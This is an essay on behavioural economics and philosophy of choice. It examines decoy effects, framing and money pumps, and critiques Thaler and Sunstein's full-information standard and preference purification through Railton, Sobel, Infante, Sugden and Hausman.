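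In experiments by Douglas Wedell, people chose between gambles such as an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15, which are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. Wedell added a third gamble as a decoy. Sometimes it was a 78 per cent chance of $10, which is worse than the $12 gamble in both probability and prize, and sometimes a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is worse than the $15 gamble in both. People tended to choose the gamble that was better than the decoy in both respects. In about 20 per cent of the paired choices, they picked the $12 gamble when the decoy's prize was $10 and the $15 gamble when it was $13.

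Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, built a model of someone who wants as much money as possible but is bad at arithmetic. She estimates what each gamble is worth, with random error. She also compares the gambles' chances of winning and the sizes of their prizes. Then she picks the gamble with the highest expected value given these estimates and comparisons.

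A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the decoy helps her. Suppose she can't multiply and knows only how the gambles rank on each feature. Chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and prizes between $0 and $20. With two gambles, each better on one feature, the rankings favour neither, and she should expect both to be worth $4.44. The $10 decoy adds a third gamble. The lowest, middle and highest of three random draws fall on average at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the range. The $12 gamble now has the best chance and the middle prize, so she should expect it to be worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50. The $15 gamble has the worst chance and the best prize, so she should expect it to be worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. With the $13 decoy instead, she should expect the $15 gamble to be worth $7.50 and the $12 gamble $3.75.

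The full model gives the same result when the arithmetic is merely unreliable. In simulations, a chooser who used both kinds of observation won more than one who relied on calculation alone, and her advantage grew as the calculation became noisier. When her calculations were perfect, the decoy had no effect. The model also matched Wedell's data closely, including a control in which the third gamble had a smaller prize than both others and people's choices did not shift. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Howes and colleagues adjusted three quantities to obtain it. When they fitted the model only to the rate at which people switched in the opposite direction, it still predicted decoy effects in the right places, but larger ones than people showed.

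The chooser in the model treats the menu as a random draw from the gambles she might meet. Wedell placed each decoy deliberately, so its position gave no information about what the other gambles were worth. A rule that works well in general therefore misled people in the laboratory, although switching between gambles worth $9.96 and $10.05 cost them at most nine cents on average. A shop that stocks an overpriced item to make another look good could cost its customers more.

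The effect is also less dependable than textbook examples suggest. Researchers have found it in birds, bees and even amoeboid organisms, and *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* cites decoy effects in markets for diamonds and pork. But Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, report that simple, seemingly irrelevant changes to an experiment can alter the effect. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the effect in people is large when the options appear as numbers and arises only in particular domains. That would make sense if people fall back on rankings when the multiplication is hard. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the features partly explain why some reverse their choices and others don't.

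### Effects that survive

Defenders of the traditional view can reply that some effects remain when people can infer nothing useful from how the options are presented. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler came close to testing this when they repeated their mug experiment with 117 students and left the price tags on, so students could learn little about a mug's shop price from being given one. The results were much as before: the median seller valued the mug at $7.00, twice as much as the median chooser, and the median buyer would pay only $2.00.

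The "at least" reading also fails for gambles over money, as McKenzie and colleagues concede. Nobody hears "500" in such a problem as "at least 500". In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked some people to imagine being given 1,000 in cash and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Others imagined being given 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both versions come to 1,500 for certain or a coin toss between 1,000 and 2,000, but 84 per cent took the certain gain in the first and 69 per cent gambled in the second.

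Incomplete preferences could still excuse these answers, since a person may have no settled view on whether the certain 1,500 is better than the toss. They can't excuse the results of another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, in which people faced two decisions together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance to gain $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance to lose $1,000.

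Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain and a gamble, and between a certain loss and a gamble. They found that 73 per cent took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Combined, those two choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When they showed the two combined gambles to another group, everyone chose the better one.

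This is a mistake by the choosers' own goals, because anyone who wants money prefers $250 to $240 and a loss of $750 to one of $760. A change of mind would not have been enough to show this convincingly. The experimenters also knew what people wanted and found an option that was better in every outcome. McKenzie and colleagues accept the example but doubt that many real decisions are so finely balanced. Still, the error of adding up gambles only after choosing them seems common enough, and someone who insures small items while playing the lottery may be making it.

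### What inconsistency costs

Two inconsistent choices might cost a person money even if nobody can say which one is wrong. The classic argument for this is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers a pear to an apple, an apple to a fig and a fig to a pear, and will pay ten cents to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with a fig and pays to swap it for an apple, then the apple for a pear, then the pear for a fig. She again has a fig but is thirty cents poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

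A similar trick works when people's preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose or to set a price, which violates procedure invariance. Suppose someone would choose lottery ticket A, which offers a good chance of a small prize, over ticket B, which offers a small chance of a big one. Asked to price them, she says $3 for A and $5 for B. A trader can sell her B for $5, let her swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer.

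Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, found 107 articles on money pumps and related arguments, but none showed a person repeatedly losing money through circular preferences. Evidence for circular preferences is itself disputed, because many experiments compare choices made at different times, and people change their minds. Of 1,036 articles on reversals between choosing and pricing, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. Among hundreds of framing studies, only a few showed an effect on anything like a real payoff, such as course credit in negotiation classes. None of 200 publications on the independence of irrelevant alternatives showed that violating it left people worse off.

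The four studies that did look found that people lose money at first and then learn. In one, reversals fell from 33 per cent of choices to under 5 per cent after nine rounds with a trader who exploited them. In another, only 2 of 54 people were still reversing after three rounds. In the 1985 study, however, reversals were already uncommon and did not become rarer, but each one cost 39 per cent less on average.

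These results are more reassuring about money pumps, where a victim notices that her money is disappearing, than about a single bad decision. A person who turns down a good price for her house because she already owns it may never find out what that cost her, and she won't get repeated rounds to learn from. Arkes and his co-authors point out that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have looked for it, found nothing and struggled to publish.

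There is a little direct evidence that consistency and success don't always go together. In a 2011 study of more than 800 people, those who violated standard rules of consistent choice earned more on average than those who obeyed them, even after the researchers allowed for income, attitudes to risk and success at school. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under Bayes' rule and whether they agreed with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. One small sample can't show that this is generally true, but false beliefs can easily be consistent with one another, and a patient who holds such beliefs would benefit more from accurate information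 than from better reasoning.

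## Full information as the standard of a good choice

Comparing a person's choices under two presentations of the same options can show that one choice was a mistake, but not which one. One way to settle this is to ask what the person would have chosen under better conditions. The best-known version comes from Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), which defends policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They say that people sometimes make inferior choices, meaning choices they would have made differently with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower".

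Their example is the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put the food in some order. Hardly anyone would want her to choose at random, or to make the customers as obese as possible, so she may as well choose the order she thinks is best for them. The definition is attractive because "best for them" depends on what the customers themselves would want under ideal conditions, not on the director's own tastes.

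### Three conditions and three faults

Each of the three conditions corrects a different fault. Someone who lacks information needs facts. Someone who has the facts but can't work out what they imply needs help with the reasoning. Someone who knows what would be best but does something else may need the temptation moved out of reach, and more facts probably won't help her.

Thaler and Sunstein's evidence doesn't always show why people choose badly. They cite a report that 61 per cent of Americans were overweight or obese, and say it is hard to claim that Americans are eating optimal diets. But the figure compares people's weight with a medical guideline, not with what they would weigh if they were ideal choosers. Some ideal choosers might accept extra weight for the pleasure of eating. Even if most of the 61 per cent are eating badly by their own standards, we can't tell from the figure whether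 they misjudge calories or can't resist dessert.

An experiment by Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler comes closer. Employees brought in statements of their retirement investments, and the researchers showed them the likely spread of retirement incomes from three portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two mimicked the average and median choices of colleagues, but the employees were not told this. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The employees could presumably have looked up most of the facts about their funds, but few people can turn them into a forecast of income, so the fault was probably in the reasoning. The evidence is fairly good because the employees themselves judged the results. Still, a forecast of income leaves out other things an investor might care about, such as avoiding tobacco companies.

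People who welcome a restriction on themselves most likely do so because their willpower is limited. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria that puts desserts in a separate place, so diners have to get up again to fetch one. Standard economic analysis implies that this makes dessert-eaters worse off and nobody better off, yet some diners would prefer it because they could resist a dessert across the room but not one in front of them. In a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed in advance to save more each time they got a raise. Those who joined at the first company to try it raised their savings from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of pay in a little over two years. Very few dropped out, but this is limited evidence that they approved of the result, since inertia also keeps people in schemes they never chose.

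### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers developed the full-information standard to explain what is good for a person, which is a different question from whether she is rational. On the simplest desire-based account, something is good for a person if she wants it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The natural fix is to ask what she would want if she knew them.

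Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring this approach. Mill compared pleasures by asking which one people would prefer if they were fully acquainted with both. Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered identifying the good with what someone would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The diner would therefore need more than the kind of facts printed on a food packet. She would have to know how she would feel an hour after eating 400 grams of pasta, as vividly as if she had already eaten it.

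In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tried to turn the idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, without praise, reward or pressure from anyone else. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers and still wants to eat would have a rational desire. Brandt accepted this kind of result, since people learn some desires so early and so firmly that reflection cannot remove them. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen, which seems to describe the compulsive eater better. Brandt's procedure corrects ignorance and careless thinking, but it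 leaves out willpower, the third of Thaler and Sunstein's conditions.

The most influential version comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Railton also imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie, even though he finds them distasteful.

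Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because a person who already knows everything has no wish to learn more. A fully informed diner would not bother to read a food label, but she might well want her ordinary self to read it.

In Railton's story, Lonnie can learn to want what is good for him without full information. He drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys lukewarm 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He recovers, and after several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton expects people's wants to match what is good for them most closely where trial and error works well. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), Sunstein and Thaler similarly expect people to choose better among ice-cream flavours than among medical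 treatments or investments.

### A rational choice that no informed person would make

Thaler and Sunstein's definition of inferior choices is not a test of irrationality, because a person can rationally depart from the choice they would make with full information, or arrive at that choice through bad reasoning. The definition is easy to mistake for such a test because Thaler and Sunstein discuss these choices under the heading "Are Choices Rational?", alongside failures to follow Bayes' rule.

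Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. Suppose that drug A is sure to bring relief and that, on the doctor's evidence, B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that leaving the patient untreated is worth 0, partial relief 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000.

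| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, so the doctor should give drug A. This doesn't depend on the exact figure for death, since B would be worth only 50 even if dying were no worse than keeping the rash. With death at −1,000, she would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that B was the cure for it to be the better choice.

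A fully informed doctor would give whichever of B and C was the cure, and never drug A, which is the rational choice for a doctor who doesn't know which one cures. If the uninformed doctor treated a thousand such patients rationally, she would depart from the informed choice every time, always towards the milder drug. That is a bias relative to the full-information standard, but it is not irrational. A colleague who tossed a coin between B and C would match the informed choice about 500 times and kill about 500 patients.

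Grading choices by how often they match an informed person's would rank the reckless doctor, who guesses between drugs B and C, above the careful one, who gives drug A. This is a danger when economists use pharmacists as their model of the informed shopper. The gap between the careful doctor's results and an informed doctor's does show how much the missing knowledge would be worth. An informed doctor gets 100 for each patient and the careful one gets 80, so a test that showed whether B or C was the right drug would be worth up to 20. If the test cost 5 and the careful doctor didn't use it, we could fairly criticise her for not finding out, though giving drug A without the test would still be better than guessing.

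The condition of unlimited cognitive abilities has the same difficulty. Sunstein and Thaler point out that a chess novice loses to an experienced player because he makes inferior choices that a few hints could improve. With unlimited cognitive abilities, anyone could work out perfect play from the opening move. By that standard the world champion makes inferior choices too, and the novice may be playing as well as a beginner can with ten minutes on the clock.

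The condition about willpower is easier to defend, because a diner who gives in to temptation acts against her own judgement, whatever an ideal version of her would do.

### Bad reasoning that gets the right answer

A doctor who chooses a drug because she dreamt about it, and happens to pick the cure, makes the same choice a fully informed doctor would. But she took a 50% chance of killing the patient when a safe treatment was available.

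Errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose the diner wants a meal of 450 kcal, and her pasta contains 150 kcal per 100 grams, so that with full information she would take 300 grams. The packet wrongly lists 200 kcal per 100 grams. By that figure she should take 225 grams, but she makes a mistake in the division and takes 300, the same amount she would have chosen with full information. If a friend corrected her arithmetic but knew nothing about the packet's error, she would reason better but end up further from the informed choice. So meeting one of Thaler and Sunstein's conditions doesn't necessarily bring a person closer to the choice she would make if she met all three.

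### Having a reason and being rational

Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) gives an example of a choice that is rational given a person's beliefs but that he would not make with full information. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he has one. Yet if he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

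Suppose a man is about to drink petrol that he believes is gin. A bystander who knows what is in the bottle should stop him, because he has no reason to drink petrol. But if he had no sign that the bottle held anything else, a psychologist would find nothing wrong with his reasoning. His choice is a mistake only when judged by the facts he lacks. Railton makes a similar distinction about Lonnie, who is dehydrated and drinks milk without knowing it will make him worse. Lonnie is being sensible given his own beliefs and desires, and falls short only in what Railton calls an extended sense of rationality, which judges his action by what is good for him.

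Advice normally concerns reasons in the bystander's sense. The philosopher Donald Hubin imagines a friend who wants only to make money on the stock market and believes Megamotors is a good investment. If you know the stock will crash, it would be perverse to tell her that she ought to buy it because she believes in it. She wants advice on how to make money, not on how to act consistently with what she already thinks. But if nobody warned her and all her evidence favoured Megamotors, buying the stock would not show that she was irrational.

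Williams also thinks an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if it bears fairly closely and immediately on what he does. Otherwise, we should say only that he would have a reason if he knew the fact. The petrol in the glass easily passes this test, but next week's lottery numbers seem not to. Without this limit, everyone who failed to buy the winning ticket would be making an inferior choice, because a person with complete information would buy it.

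### Whether one person could be fully informed

The full-information choice could fail as a test of rationality and still identify what is good for a person. We could then say that drug A was second best for the patient and that milk was bad for Lonnie, without criticising either the doctor or Lonnie. Several philosophers doubt that the full-information choice can do even this. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms the following year. All three doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to her.

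Sobel gives the example of a person who wants to compare all the first kisses she might have had. She would need to know what each would be like, but after she had experienced a few, another could not be like a first kiss. If her memory were wiped before each kiss, she could not compare it with the others because she would not remember them.

Rosati's example is a choice between whole characters. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, a person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else. But fully appreciating life as someone alert to other people's feelings, or as someone stubbornly blind to them, normally requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would remain to prefer either.

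Railton had already offered a partial answer. We often know how learning one more fact would change what someone wants, and a large change in belief can come about through many small ones, so we might extrapolate step by step to full information. He admitted that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. First kisses are a clear case where the order matters. Norlin suggests requiring only that the ideal person know everything she is capable of knowing, and he doubts that Rosati has shown the all-knowing adviser to be impossible.

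This objection is strongest when a choice changes the person who makes it, such as a choice of career or religion. Someone who eats 300 grams of pasta on Monday and 400 on Tuesday keeps much the same tastes, so she can compare the two meals. She still might not have a single fixed preference, since the order of the food in a cafeteria might sway even a perfect reasoner. Railton himself allowed that several options could tie for best.

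### What the informed self would advise

Another objection is that a fully informed person might no longer care about the same things. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. We can infer very little about what would make the labourer's life go well from the informed self's wish to work on a hard problem. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition behind this kind of objection, that we shouldn't judge someone's life by ends completely alien to her own.

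Knowledge can also change what people want without correcting any mistake. If the diner vividly pictured her pasta being digested, she might lose her appetite, but that wouldn't mean she had been wrong to want dinner. Railton noticed a version of this problem, in which the knowledge a person needs to discover what is good for her may change the wants we hoped to learn about.

Asking the informed self for advice is meant to solve this problem. The mathematician can see that the labourer would get nothing from theorems and recommend something else. Shemmer argues that this solution relies on an unstated assumption that the adviser wants what is good for the person advised. One person's wishes for another needn't be good for the other. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often for John's own benefit. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his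 ordinary self, we would conclude that he perversely wanted his ordinary self to suffer, not that hard work was good for his ordinary self.

Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be a circular remedy, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote her well-being, which the account was supposed to define. Shemmer instead tries requiring that the advice be reasonable, and that someone the person has good reason to trust could see its justification. He finds that the only workable version of the account conflicts with our ordinary idea of well-being.

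The circularity matters for disputes about bias as well as for definitions. Suppose two officials ask what a well-informed adviser would tell the diner. The official who values a long life would imagine her recommending 300 grams, and the one who values pleasure would imagine her recommending 400. Each might sincerely believe that the answer reflected what the diner would want if well informed.

Rosati also worried that people may not care what their adviser wants for them. For example, a tactless person's adviser must empathise with his friends to understand how it feels when he freely points out their faults. But if he lacks empathy himself, his adviser's wishes may move him no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who craves chocolate would move someone who hates it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about who she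 wants to be are among her motivations. This helps with a tactless person who would like to be kinder, but not with one who is content as he is.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account fails however we work out the informed adviser's wishes. He imagines David, who is miserable abroad and about to listen to dull news on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. If only the informed David can know that music is good for him, Zhuang says, the account risks being circular. If we infer it from David's love of music, the account depends on his present state of mind, and it misses people who have never heard music but would love it. If we infer it from what the informed David would come to enjoy, the account gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

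The last step seems the weakest. Sobel points out that if he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, that is enough to connect the ice cream with what suits him, even if he doesn't want it now. Parents use the same reasoning when they tell a child to try something because she might like it. The first step isn't decisive either, because the fact about what David would enjoy doesn't become circular when an observer doesn't know it.

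### Why improve the chooser at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why an account based on people's wants should use their informed wants rather than their actual ones. Sobel summarises Enoch's argument with an analogy. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the watch's reading decided what time it was, we would not have that reason to improve it. Similarly, giving a chooser more information makes sense if her wants are supposed to detect an existing fact about what is good for her, but then her wants don't decide what is good for her.

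Sobel answers with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order, so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil the first one. They could do this without knowing which flavour would win, because they want her to respond to the ice cream as it really tastes. By the same reasoning, someone who wants an option because she misunderstands it wants something that isn't on offer, and informing her lets her respond to the option as it is.

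This is a good reason to give weight to informed wants. It also supports part of the requirement about cognitive ability, since a person who can't work out what an option involves is responding to something that isn't there. But it doesn't support the requirement about willpower. A diner who takes 400 grams of pasta, knowing exactly how it will taste and affect her weight, wants the pasta as it is. Anyone who calls her helping a mistake needs another reason, most likely her own judgement that 300 grams would have been better.

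## Whether a fully informed person would have one fixed preference

Customers take more of whatever the cafeteria director puts at the front, so she can't use their actual choices to decide how to arrange the food. Thaler and Sunstein say she should instead consider what idealised versions of the customers would choose. This helps only if the idealised customers, unlike the real ones, would choose the same food wherever she put it.

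Economists use "latent preference" for the stable preference that they suppose lies behind a person's shifting choices. Reconstructing it by removing the effects of her errors is called "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume, without defending it, that latent preferences don't change with how a cafeteria displays its food. Thaler and Sunstein even argue that if the display strongly affects what customers take, the customers have no true preferences for the cafeteria director to follow. That argument is about the preferences people show in actual choices, so it doesn't contradict the assumption. But Thaler and Sunstein still need to explain where the idealised customers get a fixed preference.

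### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, choosing between cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay slightly more to have it, so he isn't indifferent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, Joe really prefers whatever SuperReasoner would choose.

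SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also has to know how much health matters to him compared with pleasure, and he can't learn that from facts about cake or fruit. If Joe's values contained a formula for combining the two, SuperReasoner could use it to calculate the ranking. Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in behavioural economics or the theory of rational choice, that such a formula must exist.

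As an invented example, suppose the cake scores 8 for pleasure and 2 for health, and the fruit scores 4 and 7. If pleasure has a weight of w and health has the remaining 1 − w, the cake is worth 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w and the fruit is worth 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w. The cake is better if w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. But Joe's values may settle only that w is between 0.45 and 0.65, a range in which either could be better. Full information would make the scores exact without narrowing that range.

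SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front. If he had concluded that the fruit was better, his self-control would let him resist the cake, but he has reached no conclusion. Infante and colleagues can't find a principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following this inclination. If they are right, the director learns that he wants whichever food she puts at the front.

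The argument shows only that we can't infer a mistake from the fact that Joe follows the display. It doesn't prove that anybody's values leave cake and fruit unranked. If Joe's weight on pleasure were between 0.3 and 0.5, SuperReasoner would take the fruit every time, and Joe would be making a mistake whenever the display led him to the cake.

One could reply that a rational person must be able to rank any two options. Hausman calls this a boundary condition on rational choice, because preferences can't always determine what someone chooses if some are missing, but he doesn't think sound reasoning always produces a ranking. Suppose SuperReasoner accepts the requirement and arbitrarily decides to count fruit as better from now on. He is now consistent, but he made up the preference. Joe never had it, and the director can't find out which option an imaginary person would have decided to prefer.

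Money pumps also don't show that rational people need a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues mention someone who refuses every exchange. She keeps a mug if she starts with a mug and keeps the money if she starts with money, so no fixed ranking explains her choices, but no trader can profit from her.

### What counts as the same option

Infante and colleagues, drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach's earlier work on framing, question whether Joe is inconsistent at all. Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back" on Monday, and between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back" on Tuesday. Those are four different options, and he can consistently prefer the one at the front on both days. He looks inconsistent only if a theorist treats the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same option. Bacharach held that decision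 theory doesn't specify which things count as the same.

Without some limit, this would excuse everyone. A theorist could write the plate, the wording or the time of day into the description of the options, and nobody could ever violate invariance. Dietrich and List (2016) suggest in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that people focus on only some properties of the options, and choose the option whose salient properties they like best. Context can change which properties someone focuses on, or she may care about a property that itself depends on the context. A polite guest who won't take the last apple cares that it is the last one, so that belongs in the description of the apple. Joe is probably different, because a prominent cake makes him think about how it tastes, but he would presumably deny that being at the front makes it a better cake.

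Infante and colleagues accept that Bacharach's point is weaker against Hausman, who defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that the position of the food is irrelevant to its value. SuperReasoner then can't think the cake is better when it is at the front, but he can still take it then because he has no view about which food is better. Their argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on Bacharach's, which most of us would resist by saying that the cake is the same wherever it is placed.

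### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues' broader objection is that preference purification treats a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has a complete and fixed ranking of the options, but the shell gives it poor information, introduces errors into its reasoning and fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent prefers. In a follow-up, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that nobody literally believes in such an agent. They object that economists proceed as if people could form fixed preferences whenever nothing interferes, although no psychological theory implies that they can.

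A psychologist can explain why Joe takes the cake by describing how the display directs his attention and how attention affects the weight he gives to taste. Calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation, and it is often hard to say which one would deserve that label. Infante and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, to be delivered at a set time one week later. Workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon rather than just after lunch. Today's hunger seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but it is unclear whether hungry people overrate a Mars bar or full people underrate it. If the snack is due in the late afternoon, the hungry worker may be the better judge of what she will enjoy.

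A defender could identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, and the shell with fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that the automatic processes evolved first, and that reflection seems to have developed to help when they run into difficulty. If so, there is no obvious reason why reflection alone could rank everything. This argument is speculative, but it shows that the defender needs evidence that reflection can do this.

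Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker made the most careful attempt to purify preferences of bias in 2001. They considered a doctor treating an unconscious patient who had given inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor uses the answers to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and gives extra weight to losses, then works out what the patient would have chosen without doing either. Infante and colleagues object that people answering such questions know the probabilities, because the questions state them. Someone may choose as if they had a false belief about a probability, but there is no actual false belief to correct.

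Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor using the method to reach a decision, which she has to do somehow. An economist who maps unemployment has to assign each person one home, including people with two homes or none, and nobody thinks the map shows where those people really live. Infante and colleagues call this regularising the data. Regularising the patient's answers may be sensible, but it doesn't show that any of them was an error.

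### Hausman's defence

Hausman agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent, but denies that purifying preferences requires one. He asks us to imagine that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts about Joe are enough to say that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking straight.

Infante and colleagues answer by describing more of Joe's character. Their Joe also cares about life's small pleasures. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks there is room for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides that today is a day for spontaneity. Later, he sees his waistline in the mirror and regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat the fruit. Hausman sides with the Joe in front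 of the mirror, and needs a reason for doing so. If we asked Joe which mood shows his true self, his answer would probably depend on his mood at the time. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden makes the general claim that "context-dependence goes all the way down". He means that people's thoughts about what matters in life shift with the situation, just as their choices do.

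Whether Hausman is right about Joe seems to depend on when Joe feels the regret. If he thinks, even as he reaches for the cake, that he would do better to have the fruit, then he is acting against a judgement he holds both in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror. Sugden and his colleagues can accept this, and they allow that a two-part model of the mind may suit a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit. Regret that Joe feels only in front of the mirror is much weaker evidence that Hausman is right.

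Hausman has since conceded most of the point. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) contrasts Gertrude, who drinks wine in *Hamlet* without knowing that it is poisoned, with a friend called Mary, who is close to diabetic and takes a second helping of chocolate mousse. Gertrude wanted wine and didn't want poison, so her choice was a mistake by her own preferences. Mary knew what was in the mousse and preferred to eat it at the time, though she wishes the next morning that she had refused it. Hausman now thinks that an economist who purifies preferences like Mary's is "inventing a preference ordering where none exists".

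He would instead judge such choices by prudential rules of thumb. The cafeteria director can put the healthier food in front because this will do little harm and probably benefit many customers, even though she can't know whether it will benefit any particular one. This policy is reasonable, but it no longer rests on the claim that Joe is mistaken by his own standards.

### Coherence without an inner agent

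In 2023, the philosopher Lukas Beck proposed another way to do without the inner agent. He bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing the fruit and that the choice is up to him. Coherence then requires him to intend to choose the fruit. If he intends to take the cake, we can make him coherent by changing that one intention.

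We could also make Joe coherent by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Beck recognises this problem and suggests breaking such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people. On this view, we should keep the intention because health is generally good for people. This might help an official who wants evidence about Joe's welfare, but it can't show that Joe failed by his own goals, because the deciding fact is about people in general. It is also doubtful that Joe was incoherent, since one slice of cake won't ruin his health and he can eat it while still intending to stay healthy.

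Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, generalises the difficulty. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that there is a fact about which preferences a person ought to have, since the rules of consistency tell her to settle on a ranking and don't tell her which one. Thoma's example is someone comparing three flats, C, D and E:

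| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She compares the flats two at a time and prefers whichever has more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences form a cycle. Reversing any one of the three comparisons would make them consistent, but the best flat would be C if she reversed the first, D if she reversed the second, and E if she reversed the third. On Beck's account, these look like three equally close coherent versions of her, and each would rent a different flat.

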